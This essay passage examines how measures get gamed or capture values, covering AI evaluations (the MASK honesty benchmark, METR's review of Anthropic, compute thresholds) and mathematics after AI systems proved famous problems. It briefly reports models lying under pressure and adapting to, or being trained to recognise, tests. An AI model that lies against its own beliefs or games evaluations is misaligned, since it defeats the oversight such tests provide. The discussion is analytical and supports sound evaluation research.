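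Several of the same researchers then tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. Their MASK benchmark (2025) uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. The model counts as lying only if it contradicts its own belief, so sincere mistakes are not penalised. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. A minimum score on a test like this would be harder to reach through general progress alone, although developers could still train models to recognise the test.

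### Governing by inquiry

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that governments rely too much on measurement. They say the tests used to oversee AI come from the same competitive industry as the models. They also say that while schools have to work out how to teach to a test, AI benchmarks feed directly into the reward, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone planning it. They would rather see AI governed through learning and inquiry.

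Their objection is strongest for tests of behaviour that developers also use in training. It is weaker for hidden tests, and it hardly applies to training compute, because a model can't change how many operations its developer used to train it. But even an accurate count of those operations can be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what inquiry can achieve, because its staff could ask researchers what the numbers meant and compare explanations. They also noticed that "not yet by a factor of 2" was less informative than "roughly 2" would have been. A fixed test would not have revealed this, since the statement was consistent with the company's central estimate.

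But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and an evaluator in this position may be well informed yet unable to make a company act. Anthropic could decline METR's requests and redact its findings. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through, which would have covered how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

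Judgement without numbers is also harder to enforce. If a law requires developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a court can decide fairly easily whether a company broke it. It is much harder to prove that a company's inquiry into its own model was not curious enough. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about their letter Z example. They accept that companies could game a limit on perplexity, but think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a concrete number.

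Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026) argues for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Independent checks would address the complaint that the industry tests itself. A count of real harms would also be harder to game than a benchmark, but it would come too late to prevent a harm like a pandemic.

A law can use a number to decide when an inquiry starts and leave the conclusion to people. The EU's rule on compute already works partly this way, since a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can investigate models below it. Such a number doesn't have to measure danger precisely as long as it is easy to check. The inquiry will be much more useful if the law also gives evaluators the right to see the evidence, instead of leaving them to rely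 on the company's permission as METR did.

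## How do measures change what people value?

People who work towards a measure for a few years may come to want a high score for its own sake. This is harder to undo than a threshold that no longer tracks danger, which a government can revise. Philosophers and sociologists have studied this effect mostly in universities and public offices. It became urgent for mathematicians in 2026, when AI began to solve the problems they had used to judge one another's work.

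### Wanting the number

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a European holiday that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. He guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than their other reasons.

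He calls this value capture. It happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming find a simpler version of those values in their surroundings, usually a number, adopt it unchanged and let it dominate their decisions. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview about his book *The Score* in which he says that "the simplified version takes over".

Value capture differs from gaming a measure. A dean who hires her own unemployed graduates for a few months to improve her law school's employment figures knows that she is faking and would stop if nobody published the figures, whereas a dean whose values had been captured would be proud of them. Value capture also differs from Goodhart's law because it can happen even if the measure stays accurate, and the Fitbits on that holiday may have counted every step correctly.

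C. Thi Nguyen accepts using a proxy if people keep checking whether it serves their goal. For example, someone who feels stiff from sitting at a laptop might set a step target, check after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. He worries more about an academic who says she cares about truth and wisdom but now judges each of her articles by its citations. She would still describe her values as she did 20 years ago, so a survey might not detect the change.

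### Why people adopt other people's measures

Numbers are attractive partly because they are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is easy to process, such as when it is in a more legible font. Clear targets are also pleasant, as in games, where players always know what they are trying to do and how well they are doing. And a shared number makes it easy to justify yourself. Two academics can compare citation counts in seconds, while it is hard to explain to a stranger why you love an obscure comedy.

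These attractions can work without any reward. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index, and the index's makers called the ranking a gross oversimplification in a long accompanying report. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report but became very keen to move up the ranking, although no money depended on it. This looks like value capture, though some politicians may only have wanted a higher rank to show to voters.

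According to C. Thi Nguyen, people who adopt an institution's measure as it stands lose the chance to fit their values to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to progress up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them with as much control as he could, and he came home from climbing trips rested and happy. He could change his goal because he treated his dread as evidence against it. People who take a measure as it stands give up this kind of adjustment. They can't, for example, change how a Fitbit counts steps.

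His argument depends on people choosing better goals for themselves than an institution would choose for them. That is plausible for an enthusiastic climber, but someone who would otherwise sit at home may well benefit more from a crude step target. He accepts that value capture is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

### Numbers in place of trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter examined why institutions prefer numbers. A written opinion can be subtle, but a reader needs to know a lot about the situation to use it. A number leaves out most of the detail, so officials who have never met can pass it around and add it to other numbers.

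The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only local people could say how big it should be. Anyone can measure an acre, but ten acres might not feed a family. A king who gave each soldier ten acres could prove that he had treated them alike, even though some would get much better land than others.

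Porter thinks officials use numbers partly as a substitute for trust, and need them most when outsiders doubt their judgement. US Army engineers, for instance, developed cost–benefit analysis partly to defend their choice of water projects against suspicious politicians and rival agencies.

### Law schools and their rankings

In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study how rankings by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* affected American law schools. C. Thi Nguyen uses the book as his main case. Before the rankings, law schools pursued different missions. Some trained scholars, some prepared students for corporate work, and others served poor communities nearby.

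The ranking gave no credit for much of this. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking, and donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and concentrated on the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates, which the formula rewarded most. An applicant who had spent three years running a tenants' advice centre became less attractive than one with a slightly higher test score.

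The deans may still have valued their old missions and changed course only because they had to. C. Thi Nguyen thinks the students are a clearer case of value capture. Before the rankings, students worked out what they wanted from a legal career by visiting schools and talking to people. Afterward, most of the students whose online discussions Espeland and Sauder read seemed to want the "best" school, and took "best" to mean highest-ranked. Employers look at rankings too, so some of these students were probably just being practical. A better test of value capture would be how many students chose the higher-ranked of two schools that offered the same job prospects at the same price.

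### What shared measures are good for

The old way of choosing a law school may have worked best for people who already knew some lawyers. A student whose parents had never been to university could learn from a ranking what a lawyer's daughter heard at home. Public numbers also make favouritism harder to hide. If a dean admits a donor's son because she feels he has promise, other people can hardly dispute her feeling, but they can see that something is wrong if his scores are very low.

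Shared measures also let large groups work together. People who want to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates need a target they all understand the same way. C. Thi Nguyen agrees, but sees much less to gain from a common standard for fitness or music. He proposes "value federalism", under which people would set some values for everyone, some within small communities and some for themselves.

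Even a group that chooses its own targets can lose goals it has no way to measure. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, humanities departments campaigned together and agreed to ask for 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for more creative work, but nobody had a measure of creativity that a changing group of representatives could track for years.

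Mathematics has long had an unusually good shared measure. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an unknown clerk in Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Hardy had no reason to trust him but could judge the theorems in the letter.

### Why a famous problem was a good proxy

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

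The declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. It warns that companies could destroy fertile ground for new ideas by mass-producing true-or-false answers.

The proxy had worked because a famous problem was one that many capable people had failed to solve with the methods they knew. Whoever solved it almost certainly had a new idea, and had to explain it well enough to convince other experts. For example, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by connecting two distant parts of mathematics. The theorem, that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube and likewise for higher powers, has few uses of its own, but others extended Wiles's methods to many more problems. Over the years, mathematicians simplify such ideas in talks and discussions until,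 ideally, a student can learn them from a textbook.

People also learn from problems they never solve. The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, as he recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He started with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that taking differences four times turns fourth powers into a constant 24, and that taking them n times turns nth powers into n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

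### What changes when a machine finds the proof

The mathematician Dave Anderson says in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) that research used to require many hours of working through examples, guessing at intermediate results and finding out why the guesses were wrong. Now someone can paste an open problem into a chatbot and get a proof in an hour or two without doing any of this work. Having the proof is then no evidence that the person understands anything about the problem.

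A correct proof may also be too long to learn from. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, which confirmed every step. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take one person more than 23 working years. Within days, mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a guide for human readers.

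The code is no less valuable as a proof, and people may yet learn much from it, but it shows that a solution is no longer a sure sign of new human understanding. AI companies also often announce solutions without a proper write-up that separates new ideas from routine steps and credits earlier work. The declaration's signatories think this disrupts how mathematicians pass on ideas, because someone has to want to develop an idea before it can reach a textbook.

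Some machine proofs do seem to contain ideas that people can use. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to results that OpenAI released in October. In it, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which is to replace one kind of geometric space with another from a different field. He found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered extremely different. He called the solutions deeply creative and learned from them that his method applied more widely than he had known. However, Sauer had invented the trick, so he was more likely than most to recognise it.

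### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In his contribution to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he says mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. They moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later accepted proofs that relied on computers.

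He also points out that nobody understands everything they use, and that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. He sees a machine proof that software has checked as one more tool that mathematicians can use without fully understanding it. If interpreting such proofs takes many mathematicians working together, they will have to think harder about which ones are worth the effort.

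The classification differs from an unread machine proof because each part of it had been understood by at least one person. A mathematician who relies on a theorem she hasn't understood can usually ask someone who has. If a machine found the proof and nobody has studied it, she can only ask another machine.

Timothy Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge that satellite navigation has made trivial. Nobody misses the old methods, but sailors wanted to know where they were, and a satellite receiver shows them. If mathematicians mainly want to know why a theorem is true, a machine that only confirms it gives them less than a receiver gives a sailor. The comparison works much better for an engineer who needs a theorem to be true and doesn't care why.

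In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to care about human understanding. He is sure that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers OpenAI released in October, they would find new uses for them, some of practical value. He adds that this reason disappears if people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too. The argument would then be more about whether people want to take part in mathematics than about what it produces.

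### Did mathematicians do this to themselves?

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, was completely dissatisfied with the declaration. In a reply that appears alongside Timothy Nguyen's, he accepts that mathematics is about understanding but objects that universities have always rewarded output instead. Departments count papers and citations, and judge young researchers by their publications. He finds it strange to spend decades building such a system and then blame machines for being very good at what it rewards.

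He is also unimpressed by the complaint that AI companies have different goals from mathematicians, because nobody had reason to expect otherwise. He thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to use their prestige to push universities to reward something better.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives an example that supports Doğan and does not involve AI. Bessis says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He thought of the proof just before a conference talk and mentioned the result at the bottom of his last slide, hoping that a young mathematician would work it out properly. He now thinks that was a mistake, because once he had claimed the result, nobody else could get credit for it. A careful account would have helped other people understand it, but the reward was for being first.

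Doğan's criticism is right about universities, but the medallists can be right too. Departments could count papers without much harm as long as writing a good paper required understanding. Counting papers does much more harm once people can use AI to get theorems without understanding them, so AI can be why this old flaw now matters.

### Solving problems as a goal of its own

Gowers refused to sign for a different reason. He has held for a quarter of a century that mathematicians lie along a spectrum. At one end are people who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a very important means to that end. At the other are people who want to understand and see problems as the means. He worries that the declaration tells a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He still agrees with much of it, including that mathematics is in crisis.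 (OpenAI has given him free and early access to models, but he says it has never paid him.)

His argument makes it harder to say whether theorems have captured mathematicians' values. For people at one end of his spectrum, solving problems was never a proxy for anything, so they haven't swapped a rich value for a simple one. It would be condescending to tell them that they really want something else. But wanting a problem solved is different from wanting to solve it. Someone who has wondered for 30 years whether a conjecture is true may be delighted when a machine settles it, but someone who loves the struggle of working on it loses that.

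### A third of the famous problems in six months

The supply of such problems is shrinking fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. AI did more than find counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

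The count also relies on a proxy, since a problem may get many mentions because it is easy to state. More importantly, it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the solutions. If mathematicians fully understood all four solutions from the record year but eventually understand only six of the latest 32, the share understood would fall from 100% to 19%. A solved problem would then be a far worse sign of understanding, yet people would have gained more understanding from these six months than from the record year. The medallists could therefore be right that the proxy no longer works, even if human understanding is growing.

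djbinder compares the situation to that of professional Go players, who kept competing with each other after machines became better than all of them. Mathematicians can't do quite the same, because a theorem stays proved. A student can still prove it again for pleasure, but no journal will publish the result.

### What young mathematicians say

Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, which came out in late October. Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives many of the results:

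| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% | 9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Chance of getting a tenured job | 76% | 7% |

He says this is what a dying field looks like, but the survey cannot support a claim that strong. It began as a questionnaire for one department. The organisers wanted to write to the faculty about the problems AI was causing, so worried students probably had more reason to answer. The replies came from nearly 60 institutions, an average of four to five people from each. The first question was whether the chance of staying had changed, not by how much, so a student whose chance fell from 60% to 58% counts the same as one who has decided to quit. None of the students had left yet. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood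 may have worsened since.

The survey also asked people why they had chosen mathematics. According to DeepTech, understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty both ranked above solving problems. More than half said they would leave if their work consisted only of digesting and explaining machine proofs. They may want to find ideas for themselves, even though digesting a proof is a way to understand it. Some also doubt that anyone would pay for such work or that people would be needed for it for long. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher who has used AI heavily in a few papers, writes in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that he can feel the difference between finding ideas himself and digesting them, although he enjoys rediscovering even known ideas.

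Many of these young mathematicians seem to be in the same position as the law school deans. About 55% dislike using AI for research, yet roughly 17% pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, largely because they fear falling behind in publishing. They are pursuing a measure because jobs depend on it, and if they would gladly stop, this isn't value capture.

Another answer is harder to interpret. 86 respondents said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, and only 6 said they would be very happy. Some may care about being first more than they admit, but a person who wanted only to understand might also be upset at losing the work that leads to understanding. Anyone without a permanent job also has reason to be unhappy about losing a publication. Asking tenured professors the same question would help, since they could lose the problem without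 risking their careers.

The race also affects how people treat each other. One respondent's research group showed a visitor a problem they had worked on for months, and they all agreed to tackle it without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete proof that AI had written. Other respondents have become reluctant to discuss unfinished work or to list future directions at the end of a paper. If this reluctance becomes common, understanding will spread more slowly even if everyone still values it.

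### What could universities reward instead?

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, asks in *If math is more than proof* (2026) which proxies should replace proofs. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which make clear how someone could have thought of an idea. Such an explanation can begin with a simple attempt that fails, and it may introduce a definition only after showing what problem it solves, whereas a proof can start with the definition without explaining where it came from.

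Universities have undervalued this explanatory work. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts explain their fields. Sanderson quotes him as saying that a Fields Medal makes people feel freer to take on such projects, and thinks it's a shame that anyone needs one. Sanderson admits that his proposal favours the kind of work he does, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He thinks readers can still check each new idea by asking whether they can see where it came from.

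*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) recommends that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. A candidate who let AI write her proofs would struggle to answer questions about them for an hour. But theorems helped mathematicians show their ability to people who didn't know them, and this change would give up some of that benefit. Committees may prefer candidates who speak fluent English or who studied with someone they know, and a rejected candidate can't easily show that the committee was wrong. A university could reduce the risk by having outside examiners ask every candidate similar questions and publish the reasons for their judgments.

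### How would anyone know whether understanding is growing?

Whether people understand more mathematics is partly an empirical question. One sign of growth would be that the proofs of 2026 get shorter and lecturers teach them without AI's help. Another would be that people use the ideas in those proofs to solve other problems and ask new questions, as Aaronson expects. If the number of solved problems kept rising while textbooks stayed the same and only AI systems reused the new methods, human understanding would probably be falling behind. It would be declining if fewer people each year could explain results that their teachers had understood.

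An experiment could test Anderson's claim that the struggle is necessary. Sixty graduate students could each spend 100 hours on a theorem that AI had recently proved. Half would work on the problem alone for the first 50 hours and then study an explanation of the proof, while the others would study the explanation from the start. Six months later, an examiner who didn't know which group each student was in would remove one of the theorem's assumptions and ask each student to find, without using AI, where the proof now fails. If the students who had struggled did much better, Gowers's childhood experience would be typical, and supervisors would have good reason to keep some problems away from machines. If the two groups did equally well, a good explanation could replace much of the struggle, and machine proofs would threaten understanding less than the medallists fear.

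Such tests would be most informative if nobody's career depended on the results. For example, if universities hired people based on how many explanations they had published, candidates would have AI write hundreds of them.
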